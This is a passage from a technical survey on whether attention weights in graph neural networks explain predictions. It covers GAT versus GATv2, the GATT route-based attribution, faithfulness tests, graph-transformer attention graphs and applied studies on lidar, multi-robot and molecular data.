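The receiving node can change how unequal the weights are, but not their order. For three neighbours with $s_j$ of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 whether $r_i$ is 0 or 5. If $r_i$ is −3, all three sums $r_i + s_j$ are negative, so LeakyReLU shrinks the differences between them and the weights become 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27.

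A large weight on an edge into node $i$ therefore shows that the sender is high in that layer's general ranking of nodes, and that the other neighbours of $i$ are lower. It doesn't show that the sender is especially relevant to $i$, even though the picture colours the edge between them.

Strong self-weights would keep an attention weight in a deep layer tied to one node, but static attention limits them. Node $i$ can weight itself above its neighbour $j$ only if $s_i > s_j$, and $j$ needs the opposite, so they can't both do so in a layer with one attention head. A layer with several heads computes a separate set of attention weights for each head, using that head's own $a$ and $W$. Every head is static, but each has its own ranking, so the average over heads can rank neighbours differently at different nodes.

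Brody and colleagues built a task called DictionaryLookup to show the effect of this limitation. Each graph has $k$ "key" nodes, which carry a letter and a number, and $k$ "query" nodes, which carry only a letter. Every query is connected to every key, and the network has to give each query the number of the key with the same letter. A GAT with one head could not fit even the training data, for any $k$. With ten keys, its weights favoured the same key for all ten queries. A GAT with eight heads fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs.

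Their correction, GATv2, changes the order of the operations:

$$e_{ij} = a^\top\, \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W [h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big).$$

In GAT, $a$ is applied directly after $W$, so the two collapse into a single linear step. GATv2 puts the nonlinear function between them, so the score can depend on how the two nodes compare. Suppose each node has one feature, +1 or −1, and should favour neighbours of its own kind. Let $W$ compute the two differences $h_i - h_j$ and $h_j - h_i$, and let $a$ be (−1, −1). The score is then $-0.8\,|h_i - h_j|$, which is 0 for a neighbour of the same kind and −1.6 for one of the other kind. If the receiver has one neighbour of each kind, the neighbour of its own kind gets a weight of 0.83 and the other gets 0.17. The two neighbours' weights swap if the receiver is of the other kind. Brody and colleagues use the term "dynamic" for attention that can pick a different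 neighbour for each receiver. GATv2 solved DictionaryLookup perfectly with one head, even for 100 keys.

A GATv2 weight is therefore a better candidate for showing that a neighbour mattered to a particular node. However, a reader can no longer infer the ranking at one node from the weights at another, and so has to examine each neighbourhood separately.

How much the difference matters depends on the data. Single-head GATv2 was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than single-head GAT on a large citation network (ogbn-arxiv), but its AUC was 6.5 points higher on a protein network whose nodes have 597 neighbours on average. GATv2's accuracy also fell less than GAT's when Brody and colleagues added random false edges. They consider GAT sufficient when the same ranking of influential nodes applies to every node. Veličković told them that GAT was designed for the datasets of 2017, such as Cora,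 Citeseer and Pubmed, which may well have such a ranking. The main tests of multi-layer attention also use those three datasets.

### Why averaging over layers misleads

The number of weights per edge grows with each added layer and head. The network that Veličković and colleagues trained on protein interactions has three layers with four, four and six heads, so each edge has 14 weights in each direction. For their picture of Cora, they used only the first layer of another network and summed the weights of its eight heads in both directions. They left the proper interpretation of the weights to future work.

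The usual average of attention weights over layers and heads gives each edge one score, whichever node's prediction one wants to explain. But an edge can be decisive for one node's prediction and irrelevant to another's.

In a two-layer network, suppose a target node $v$ has a neighbour $w$, which has a further neighbour $u$. A first-layer message from $u$ to $w$ can reach $v$ in the second layer, but a second-layer message from $u$ to $w$ can't affect the prediction for $v$, because there is no third layer to carry it on. Averaging the edge's attention weights across layers nevertheless counts both weights equally. The average also ignores how much weight $v$ gives $w$ in the second layer. If that weight is 0.01, the first-layer message matters little to $v$, even if $w$ gave it a weight of 0.9.

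### Following each message to its target

Shin and colleagues proposed GATT, a formula that takes each message's route into account. It needs no training and works on the weights of a trained network. It starts from the computation tree, which contains every message route that leads to one node's final features. The target node is the root. Its children are its neighbours and the target itself, because graph attention layers let a node send a message to itself (a self-loop). Each of these nodes also has its own neighbours and itself as children, and the tree has one such level per layer.

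The same edge can appear in this tree several times. In a two-layer network, the edge from $w$ to the target appears at the top, where it carries second-layer features. It appears again at the bottom, where the target receives a first-layer message from $w$ and then keeps part of it through its self-loop. The edge from $u$ to $w$ appears only at the bottom.

Shin and colleagues derive two principles from the tree. The first is proximity: edges near the target tend to appear more often, so a score should add up the appearances instead of averaging them. The second is adjustment: each appearance counts only as much as the rest of its route lets through. The score of the edge $u \to w$ for target $v$ is therefore

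$$\phi_v(u \to w) = \sum_{\text{appearances}} \alpha_1 \alpha_2 \cdots \alpha_q,$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the edge's own weight at that place in the tree and $\alpha_2, \ldots, \alpha_q$ are the weights on the rest of the route to the root.

Their worked case completes the earlier example, in which the second layer scaled a first-layer weight of 0.9 by 0.25. The edge runs from node 40 to the target, node 27, whose self-loop does the scaling. In the second layer the edge itself also has a weight of 0.25, so its two appearances give

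$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475.$$

Averaging gives 0.575, which seems close, but averaging can reverse the order of two edges. Suppose an edge from node 70 to node 40 had a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Its average would be 0.9, well above that of the edge next to the target, but its GATT score would be $0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.225$, less than half that of the nearer edge.

Building the tree for every node would be slow, because the number of routes multiplies with each layer. The same scores follow from matrix products. Let $A_m$ be the matrix of layer $m$'s weights, with receivers as rows and senders as columns. For a network of $L$ layers,

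$$\phi_v(u \to w) = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_{m+1}\big]_{vw}\, [A_m]_{wu}.$$

The first factor is the share of $w$'s vector after layer $m$ that reaches $v$. For the last layer, the product is empty and equals the identity matrix, so only edges that end at $v$ count. Since each row of weights adds up to 1, the scores of all edges, including self-loops, add up to $L$. Adding the first-layer terms over all edges that leave $u$ gives the share of $u$'s raw features in the target's final vector. This share is the input weight $\beta$ from the previous section, with learned attention in each layer instead of plain averaging.

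### How well the scores predict a change in confidence

To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues trained single-head GAT and GATv2 models on seven datasets. For 100 random target nodes in each dataset, they set the raw attention score, before the softmax, to zero for each edge that could affect the node. They measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell and correlated the fall with the edge's attribution score. The table gives Pearson correlations, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

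| Dataset and layers | GAT, GATT | GAT, average | GATv2, GATT | GATv2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Cora, 3 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Citeseer, 2 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Citeseer, 3 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Pubmed, 2 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Pubmed, 3 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Arxiv, 2 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| Arxiv, 3 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

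For GAT, the averaged weights are poor at two layers and worse at three. The drop also occurs on two of the three other datasets, which are small networks of university web pages. Averaging works less well with depth because more of the weights belong to messages that never reach the target or are much weakened when they do. GATT does not decline on Cora or Citeseer, and declines only slightly on Pubmed.

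An ablation with two variants supports this account. The first adds up an edge's attention weights across its appearances without adjusting for the rest of the route, so the edge from node 40 to node 27 would score $0.25 + 0.9 = 1.15$. The second keeps the adjustment but averages over the appearances, which gives 0.24.

| Dataset and layers (GAT) | GATT | No adjustment | Averaged appearances | Average over layers |
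|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 2 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Cora, 3 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Citeseer, 2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Citeseer, 3 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Pubmed, 2 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Pubmed, 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

Leaving out the adjustment lowers the score by 0.05 to 0.11 at two layers and by 0.20 to 0.43 at three. The drop is larger at three layers because, without the adjustment, the later weights on a route are left out, and a longer route has more of them.

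The ablation also leaves it unclear how much of the success is due to attention. At two layers, adding up each edge's weight wherever it appears in the tree already brings the correlation to about 0.8. The tree depends only on the graph, so edges near the target would tend to score higher even if attention had learned nothing. For example, on a path of five nodes where each node averages itself and its neighbours, all the weights involved are one third, but the two-layer GATT score for target node 3 is 0.44 for the edge from 2 to 3 and 0.11 for the edge from 1 to 2. None of the baselines applies the GATT formula to uniform weights, which would separate the contribution of learned attention from that of position. Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison with uniform weights served a similar purpose for text.

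GATT also does worse on rank correlation. On Arxiv, its Pearson correlation for the two-layer GAT is 0.78, but its Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the edges, is 0.26. This is probably because a few edges next to the target have both large scores and large effects, while GATT orders the many remaining edges much less accurately.

Extra heads can weaken the correlation. Shin and colleagues average the heads in each layer before applying the formula. With eight heads, the correlation on Cora stays at about 0.85 for a two-layer GAT but falls from 0.86 to 0.70 for a three-layer GAT. On Pubmed it falls from 0.85 to 0.60.

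### The weak results for GATv2

With GATv2, no correlation on the four datasets in the first table exceeds 0.17. GATT still has a higher correlation than averaging in every row, but a correlation of 0.10 means its scores account for about 1% of the variation in the effects. By rank correlation, it does slightly worse than averaging on Pubmed and Arxiv. Two versions of SuperGAT, another attention network, gave correlations between 0.12 and 0.17 on Cora. Of the four kinds of attention tested, only the original GAT gave high correlations.

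Shin and colleagues attribute the difference to static attention, since weights that follow one ranking behave more predictably. They point out that GATT still predicts well whether the intervention changes the predicted class, which they consider the most important measure in practice. On this task, its AUC for GATv2 on Cora is 0.96 at two layers and above 0.99 at three.

Some of these AUC figures are probably based on very few edges that changed the predicted class. Random scores should give an AUC close to 0.5, but in the same experiments they gave 0.13 for the two-layer GATv2 on Pubmed and 0.76 for the three-layer GATv2 on Citeseer. Such values would be very unlikely if many edges had changed the prediction. GATT's AUC of 0.997 in the Pubmed case is therefore weaker evidence for GATT than it looks.

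By this test, the conclusion that attention-based GNNs are "highly explainable" is well supported for GAT but not for GATv2. GATv2's weights can express more about a pair of nodes, but they predict the effects less well.

### Known paths and houses

In two artificial tasks, the edges that determine the answer are known. In Infection, a few nodes of a random graph are infected, and the network has to output each node's distance from the nearest infected one. The correct explanation is the path from that infected node to the node in question. In BA-Shapes, 80 house-shaped groups of five nodes are attached to a larger random graph, and the network has to tell whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses. The correct explanation is the edges of the house. The table gives the AUC for finding the correct edges in three-layer models.

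| Method | Infection, GAT | Infection, GATv2 | BA-Shapes, GAT | BA-Shapes, GATv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.998 | 0.863 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Average over layers | 0.879 | 0.472 | 0.798 | 0.788 |
| Gradient (saliency) | 0.824 | 0.771 | 0.956 | 0.963 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.947 | 0.785 | 0.623 | 0.523 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.927 | 0.761 | 0.892 | 0.932 |
| PGExplainer | 0.717 | 0.818 | 0.829 | 0.500 |
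| FastDnX | 0.657 | 0.506 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

The last three rows are post-hoc explainers. GNNExplainer learns a mask over the edges for each prediction, PGExplainer trains a network to produce such masks, and FastDnX explains a simpler model trained to imitate the original.

Infection is a harder test of an explanation than BA-Shapes, because the infected node can be three hops from the target and most edges near the target aren't on the path between them. In BA-Shapes, the house surrounds the target, so any method that favours nearby edges has an advantage. Shin and colleagues observe that GATT concentrates on the closest edges even within the house.

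The GATv2 result on Infection is the clearest case against averaging. The network classified 99.9% of the test nodes correctly, but its averaged weights were slightly worse than chance at identifying the path. When GATT traced the same weights to the target, they reached an AUC of 0.863, so the weights contained much of the relevant information and averaging lost it.

GATT also extends to whole graphs. If the readout sums the node vectors, one can sum the edge scores over all targets. On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, this predicted changes of class with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.47 for averaging. On a dataset of hospital contacts, the AUCs were 0.60 and 0.57, respectively.

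The calculation is fast. For 10,000 target nodes on Arxiv, the matrix version took about 15 minutes, compared with more than three hours for Integrated Gradients, over eight for GNNExplainer and almost 15 for PGExplainer. Plain gradients took under four minutes. A version that computes all edges at once took 0.48 seconds for 400 nodes on BA-Shapes but ran out of memory on Arxiv.

### What the faithfulness test changes

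The correlations come from a test that alters attention and leaves the input unchanged. Shin and colleagues chose this test because deleting an edge may produce a graph unlike the training data. But when the layers are linear and later attention weights stay fixed, a change in one message is multiplied by the later weights on its route to the target. GATT's formula includes the same product. A high correlation therefore partly confirms that the formula follows the network's arithmetic, which averaging does not. It is weaker evidence that the prediction would change if the edge were missing from the data.

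Setting a raw score to zero is also an unreliable way to reduce attention. If three edges have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, zeroing the first lowers its weight from 0.67 to 0.21, but zeroing the third changes nothing. If the scores are −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6, zeroing the third raises its weight from 0.27 to 0.40.

This may contribute to the weak GATv2 results. GAT applies LeakyReLU last, so a sum of −5 becomes a raw score of only −1. GATv2 applies $a$ last, so a raw score can be −5. Setting these scores to zero multiplies the edge's term in the softmax by about 2.7 in GAT but by about 148 in GATv2. Zeroing the score of an edge that had almost no weight, and so a tiny GATT score, could then have a large effect. Whether this happened often in the trained models depends on the sign and size of their raw scores, which the published results don't include.

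Deleting edges doesn't resolve the question either, because "deleting" can mean two things. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes between removing an edge from the graph and silencing its message. Suppose three messages have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first edge is removed, the softmax runs over the other two, and their weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27. If the first message is silenced instead, they stay at 0.24 and 0.09. The two operations give identical results in a network that sums unweighted messages, but different results in GATv2.

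Di Mauro and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to build two edge rankings, one for removing an edge and one for silencing its message, and evaluated each ranking under both operations. In all three GATv2 comparisons they could analyse, each ranking scored better than the other under the operation it was built for. All three used molecules, so the result may not hold for citation networks. It does show that a faithfulness score can favour an explanation because both use the same definition of removal. They regard neither operation as correct in general. Removing the edge suits a question about a missing bond or citation, and silencing the message suits a question about how information moves through the network. Zeroing a raw attention score is a third operation, since it keeps the edge but rescales the other weights.

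### What a product of weights leaves out

Even with a perfect test of routes, GATT would not measure everything that determines an edge's effect on the prediction. Its products contain only attention weights, so a route can have a high product even if it carries a short vector or a nonlinear function suppresses most of its message. The scores are also never negative, so two edges with equal weights get the same score even if one neighbour's message raises the probability of the predicted class and the other's lowers it by as much.

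Researchers on transformers, the attention networks behind modern language models, have long used a similar product, called attention rollout, and have become careful about what they say it represents. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses terms such as "information flow" only for the propagation that the product encodes, not for the exact changes in the hidden features. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) calls rollout a linear approximation and notes that gradients cover the nonlinear steps it leaves out. The same caution applies to GATT, although its sparse matrices do exclude nodes outside the receptive field.

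### Attention graphs in graph transformers

A graph transformer can drop even that restriction, because any node may attend to any other, whether or not an edge joins them. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, summarise such a model by averaging the weights over the heads in each layer and multiplying the resulting matrices:

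$$A_{\text{total}} = A_2 A_1.$$

The result, which they call an attention graph, gives one weight for every pair of nodes. They considered it reasonable to average over heads because the heads' weights were positively correlated. They multiplied the matrices of successive layers because the correlation between layers was weaker and because multiplication captures indirect routes. If node $i$ attends to $j$ in the second layer and $j$ attended to $k$ in the first, $i$ has received information from $k$.

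They compared several designs on seven datasets. Two of these designs allow attention between all nodes. The biased model favours pairs that are close in the graph, and the unrestricted model has no such preference. For each, they kept the strongest weights, about as many as the input graph has edges, and used an F1 score (in per cent) to measure how well these matched the real edges. All models in the table have two heads, and the accuracies (also in per cent) are for two layers.

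| Dataset | Match, biased, 1 layer | Match, biased, 2 layers | Match, unrestricted, 2 layers | Accuracy, biased | Accuracy, unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 62 | 38 | 0.3 | 86 | 69 |
| Citeseer | 42 | 39 | 0.1 | 74 | 69 |
| Chameleon | 59 | 34 | 0.4 | 63 | 50 |
| Squirrel | 86 | 50 | 0.5 | 44 | 36 |
| Cornell | 61 | 49 | 1.0 | 62 ± 9 | 70 ± 6 |
| Texas | 58 | 47 | 3.0 | 75 ± 7 | 77 ± 8 |
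| Wisconsin | 59 | 41 | 1.5 | 78 ± 4 | 81 ± 3 |

The unrestricted model's attention has almost nothing in common with the input graph. Its attention formula doesn't use the edges, so the model could recover them only if the features of connected nodes revealed them. A user who reads these weights as showing which links in the data are important would be misled.

El and colleagues take the biased model's weaker match to the graph's edges at two layers as a sign that deeper layers develop more complex patterns. Part of the drop, however, comes from multiplying the two layers' attention matrices. Even if both layers attended only to direct neighbours, the product would put weight on nodes two hops away, and those pairs count as errors when compared with the edges.

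Their most relevant finding for explanation is that models can reach similar accuracy with different attention patterns. On the web-page datasets, where linked pages usually belong to different classes, the biased model's attention graph has its largest weights on the diagonal, so nodes attend mainly to themselves. In the unrestricted model, all the other nodes attend strongly to a few "reference nodes", and El and colleagues suggest that the model classifies a node by comparing it with these references. The two models have similar accuracy on Texas and Wisconsin, so high accuracy there isn't enough to tell which pattern a model has. On Chameleon and Squirrel, the biased model is clearly more accurate, so the comparison is less informative.

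This is another failure of premise 5, that equally good models would give similar weights, although here the models differ in design and not just in random seed. Each attention graph might still describe its own model correctly. El and colleagues look only at the weights, so it remains open whether the reference nodes contribute much to the predictions. Large weights can fall on short vectors, which then contribute little, as happens with the separator marker in BERT.

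They acknowledge that the product misses nonlinear interactions and that they studied at most two layers and two heads. The product also omits their models' skip connections. If one ignores the learned matrices and the nonlinear steps, two layers with skip connections compute

$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2 A_1,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The attention graph is only the last of these four terms. It leaves out the features that a node keeps unchanged through both layers, as well as everything that passes through attention in just one of them.

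## Tests of trained attention weights

Multiplying attention weights along routes is useful only if the individual weights are meaningful. Several studies have tested whether they are, mostly on trained networks with a single attention layer, where there are no weights to multiply across layers.

### One attention layer on tiny traffic graphs

Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Interpretability of Graph Attention Networks for Small Sparse Graph Structures*, tested attention under almost the easiest possible conditions. In their artificial graphs, a central node representing a vehicle is linked to itself and to two neighbours representing other road users. Each node has one number as its feature. A GATv2 with one layer and one head has to output the difference between the central node's number $x_0$ and that of its most relevant neighbour, the one with the largest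 value of $\sin(x_j - x_0)$. Attention acts directly on the raw numbers, so blending can't be a problem.

In the easy version, the numbers lie between 0 and π/2, and the neighbour with the larger number is always the relevant one. In the hard version, the numbers go up to π, and which neighbour is relevant depends on the central node's number. For example, if the neighbours have the numbers 2 and 3, the relevant one is 2 when the central node has 0, but 3 when it has 1.5. The table shows how often the relevant neighbour received the largest weight in 20,000 test graphs.

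| Network | Easy version | Hard version | Mean error, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATv2 | 100% | 49.7% | 0.135 |
| Separate matrix for the central node | 100% | 49.7% | 0.105 |
| Separate matrix and softplus | 100% | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| Scoring matrix reused for the central node | 100% | 93.7% | 0.039 |
| Scoring matrix reused and softplus | 100% | 96.4% | 0.020 |

GATv2's 49.7% is about what picking one of the two neighbours at random would give. GATv2 can in principle rank neighbours differently for each receiving node, but here it didn't learn to. Neumeier and colleagues trace this to the LeakyReLU in its scoring formula, which has only two slopes. If the inputs for all the candidates fall on the same side of zero, a change in the receiver's parameters shifts every candidate's score by the same amount. The softmax ignores equal shifts, so the gradient is zero and the parameters stay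 at their initial values. This is more likely with three candidates than with thirty. Replacing the LeakyReLU with the softplus function, $\ln(1 + e^x)$, whose slope changes everywhere, largely solved the problem. Over 100 random initialisations, the softplus networks were also less sensitive to their starting values.

Even in the easy version, GATv2 often gave the relevant neighbour a fairly low weight, though always the largest. Neumeier and colleagues conclude that the largest weight can point to the most relevant node but that its size doesn't measure how relevant the node is. The low weights are partly due to the task, because the correct output also depends on the central node's own number, which GATv2 can pass on only through its single weighted sum. A weight of exactly 1 on the neighbour would leave that number out of the sum, so the supposedly true weights are wrong for this network.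 The modified networks have a separate route for the central node, and in the easy version they gave the relevant neighbour a weight of at least 0.9 in more than 80% of the graphs.

The hit rate measures explanation accuracy, not faithfulness. In such a small network, the weights show exactly how much of each number enters the sum. If a GATv2 puts its weight on the wrong neighbour and then gives a wrong answer, the weights may still correctly reflect how it reached that answer. The problem, as with COLORS, is that training on the task error alone didn't produce high attention weights on the right node.

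### Removing poles and pavements from lidar scans

*Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models* (Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze, 2023) tested SEM-GAT, a network that calculates how far a car has moved between two lidar scans, which are clouds of laser-measured points. SEM-GAT proposes pairs of matching points, gives each pair an attention weight in its last layer, and uses these weights to align the two clouds. The weights therefore come from deep features, but each one controls how much an identifiable pair of points affects the alignment.

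They ranked object classes by average attention in 11 driving sequences, three of which SEM-GAT had also been trained on. Poles or pavements ranked first in every town and country sequence, and fences ranked first on the motorway. They then removed classes from the input, or set their last-layer weights to zero, and compared the shift in the attention distribution with the change in positioning error. For single classes, they describe a "strong linear correlation" between the two and take it as proof that attention weights are valid indicators of importance.

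Panagiotaki and colleagues' table of errors gives less clear results. The change in error varies about twentyfold between sequences but usually only slightly between the top three classes within a sequence. A correlation across sequences can therefore be strong even if attention is a poor guide to which class matters. The class with the most attention caused the largest change of the three in just one of the 11 sequences when they removed the nodes, and in three when they zeroed the weights. Random ranking would give three or four. They acknowledge that the single classes show no clear order and attribute this to the classes' similar attention scores.

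Removing groups of classes gives better evidence for attention. Removing the three most attended classes changed the error more than removing three random ones in eight of the nine sequences with a result for both. In the other two sequences, alignment failed without the top three. But the top three usually include pavements or terrain, while the random three are often rare classes such as bicycles and traffic signs, so the number of points removed may explain much of the difference. Oddly, in four sequences, removing all three top classes changed the error less than removing any one of them.

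### Training robots to concentrate their attention

Attention did better in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, where the graph is a team of three, four or five simulated robots that all exchange messages. The robots navigate to goals without seeing each other, pass through a narrow gap in formation, or search for a landmark. Each policy has a single GATv2 layer. The layer takes raw observations as input in blind navigation. In the other two tasks, each robot first processes its own observations. No message passing comes before the layer in any of the tasks, so each weight refers to one robot's information.

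The study adds the entropy of the attention weights to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{task} + \lambda H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i.$$

Entropy is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. Four equal weights have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. Training with this penalty therefore pushes each robot's attention weights to concentrate on only a few others.

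The researchers compared attention with GNNExplainer and with GraphMask, which either keeps or drops each edge completely. Their main score is the change in output when the explanation is removed minus the change when only the explanation is kept, so it measures necessity and sufficiency together. Attention came second to GNNExplainer with ordinary training but scored highest on all three tasks with the entropy penalty. The penalty reduced performance only slightly overall, although the results varied. With four robots in the narrow gap, the success rate rose from 0.69 to 1.0 while the average reward fell from 44.5 to 32.1.

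Some of the improvement may arise because concentrating attention can raise the score by itself. In the explanation graph, each edge's strength is its attention weight, and in the remainder graph it is one minus that weight. Suppose the test multiplies each attention-weighted message by this strength, and a robot attends equally to five robots (itself included). The explanation then keeps a fifth of the total message and the remainder keeps four fifths, so attention scores badly even if the five robots do matter equally. If one weight is 0.96 and the other four are 0.01 each, the explanation keeps 92% and the remainder 8%.

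The theoretical argument has a related gap. It shows that uniform attention minimises the distance between the explanation and the remainder,

$$D(\alpha) = \sum_{i,j} |2\alpha_{ij} - 1|,$$

and infers that lowering the entropy increases this distance. But $D$ stays at its minimum as long as no weight exceeds one half. It rises only once a robot gives most of its attention to a single robot.

Still, the penalty makes the weights easier to use as explanations, because a robot that gives nearly all its weight to one other robot can't receive much information from the rest. But training with the penalty produces a different policy, so the improved explanation doesn't apply to the policy trained without it. Attention's advantage shrank when the researchers ran navigation policies on larger teams than those in training, where attention and GNNExplainer each ranked first in some cases.

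### When the graph changes slightly

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, studied whether attention weights stay the same when the graph changes slightly. They added 20 nodes with random edges and chose the new nodes' features to do as much damage as possible. The results are for Amazon-Photo, a graph of 7,650 products. Attention change is a divergence between the weights before and after the nodes were added, divided by the number of edges. F1 again measures classification.

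| Network | F1, original graph | F1, altered graph | Attention change (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 0.82 | 0.24 | 6.7 |
| GAT with the remedy | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| GATv2 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 8.8 |
| GATv2 with the remedy | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.4 |
| Graph transformer | 0.85 | 0.81 | 2.2 |
| Graph transformer with the remedy | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.6 |

The remedy, which they call FGAI, trains a new set of weights $\tilde{w}$ to replace the original weights $w$:

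$$\min_{\tilde{w}}\ D(\tilde{w}, w) + \lambda_1 L_k(\tilde{w}, w) + \lambda_2 \max_{\delta} D(\tilde{w}, \tilde{w} + \delta) + \lambda_3 \max_{\rho} L_k(\tilde{w}, \tilde{w} + \rho).$$

Here $D$ is the difference between the predictions that two sets of weights produce, and $L_k$ is the difference between their $k$ largest weights. The first two terms keep the predictions and the top weights close to the originals. The last two make both resistant to the worst small disturbance of the weights, $\delta$ or $\rho$. In the experiments, $k$ was about half the number of edges, so the top weights were about half of all the weights.

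The fall in F1 from 0.82 to 0.24 is hard to explain from the published set-up. Hu and colleagues describe GAT as having one layer on this dataset, so even if each new node had 20 edges, the new nodes could directly affect at most 400 of the 7,650 products. Either the scores cover mainly nodes near the attack, or the network has more message passing than described.

A stable explanation can still be unfaithful, because a faithful one should change when an attack changes what the network relies on. FGAI usefully keeps both the predictions and the weights steady, but it copies its ranking from the original attention. If that ranking was wrong, FGAI's ranking will be stable but also wrong.

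Hu and colleagues also ran a removal test. They deleted up to half the edges, starting with either the largest or the smallest weights, and measured what share of the correctly classified nodes stayed correct. For GAT on the original Amazon-Photo graph, deleting each further tenth of the edges lowered that share by about 13 percentage points when they started with the largest weights, and by about 4 when they started with the smallest. On the altered graph, deleting the edges with the smallest weights improved GAT's predictions. With FGAI, deleting the edges with the largest weights still did more harm than deleting those with the smallest, even after the attack.

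The comparison lacks a control, so it is weaker evidence for attention on unaltered graphs than it looks. The softmax gives larger weights to edges into nodes with few neighbours. If attention were uniform and every node had a self-loop, an edge into a node with one neighbour would get a weight of 0.5, and an edge into a node with 99 neighbours would get 0.01. Removing the highest-weighted edges across the whole graph would therefore first cut poorly connected nodes off from their only neighbours, which may do more damage whatever attention has learned. Repeating the test with uniform weights, or ranking edges only within each neighbourhood, would separate the effect of learned attention from that of neighbourhood size.

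### Attention and the known parts of drugs

In chemistry, attention weights can be checked against experiments that show which parts of a drug touch its target. *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) compares GATv2 with QGAT, a network that uses a quantum circuit in its attention. For verubecestat, a drug candidate that blocks an enzyme involved in Alzheimer's disease, QGAT's attention overlapped with several regions that take part in binding, while GATv2's attention showed a different pattern. The study also uses Integrated Gradients because attention weights don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

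The overlap makes the picture plausible, but it comes from one molecule, and the researchers transformed the scores to increase the contrast. The network may also rely on a shortcut, as the ADRB2 network did.

The paper on *HYG-mol*, a model for predicting molecular properties, compares the model's attention weights for four molecules with the output of a program that marks pharmacophores, the features of a molecule likely to matter for binding. For dexamfetamine, the model gave the amine group a weight of 0.90 and the benzene ring 0.65, and the program marked both. However, these two parts contain seven of the molecule's ten non-hydrogen atoms, so a random choice of atoms would often have agreed as well. Four chosen examples, with no chance level for comparison, can't show how often attention is right.

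Network depth adds to the uncertainty. *Predicting Toxicity toward Nitrifiers by Attention-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks and Transfer Learning* acknowledges the blending problem and suggests correcting the attention scores by tracking how message passing changes each atom's features, much as GATT does for edges.

### How the tests can mislead

As with altered molecules, removal tests often produce graphs unlike those the network was trained on. The robot policies were trained only on teams in which every robot communicates with every other, so deleting any edge creates a kind of team that was absent from training. A street without any poles or pavements is just as unfamiliar. *GInX-Eval* (2023) attempts to evaluate explanations on graphs closer to the training data. It also scores random explanations, the known correct explanation and its inverse as reference points for the other scores.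 Few of the attention studies include such reference points.

Tests with a planted answer avoid this problem, but Faber and colleagues argue in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) that a network may solve a task without using the planted pattern, as in the earlier example of motifs A and B. In BA-Shapes, for example, the planted pattern is a house-shaped group of nodes. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that for several kinds of node, the square or the triangle inside the house led to the correct prediction nearly as reliably as the whole house, so a faithful explanation could leave out part of it.

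Faber and colleagues also objected that explanations can score well or badly for the wrong reason. As summarized in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, choosing the nearest nodes can match the planted answer without any connection to the network's reasoning. A poorly trained network can also make a good explainer score badly. Faber and colleagues proposed three artificial tasks to avoid these problems. One is Infection, which Shin and colleagues used to test GATT.

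Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, go further by setting the weights of 14 GNNs by hand instead of training them. Each network detects a particular chemical pattern, and they checked the networks on millions of molecules. Because the decision rule is known, any error in an explanation must come from the explanation method. They also built a network that reliably detects its pattern even though Integrated Gradients spreads the credit across the molecule, so Integrated Gradients isn't a safe standard for judging attention either. A hand-built attention network would be a useful test for attention weights, though it couldn't show what ordinary training produces.

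An early comparison also hurt attention's reputation. In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) compared their method with two baselines, attention and gradients, on four artificial tasks that included BA-Shapes. GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0% on the hardest task. But the attention weights came from a separately trained GAT, so the methods were explaining different networks. Ying and colleagues also averaged the weights over all layers, because a node can be both a direct and a two-hop neighbour and it wasn't obvious which weight to use. They correctly objected that the averaged scores are the same for every target node, but GATT avoids this problem and did better than GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes.

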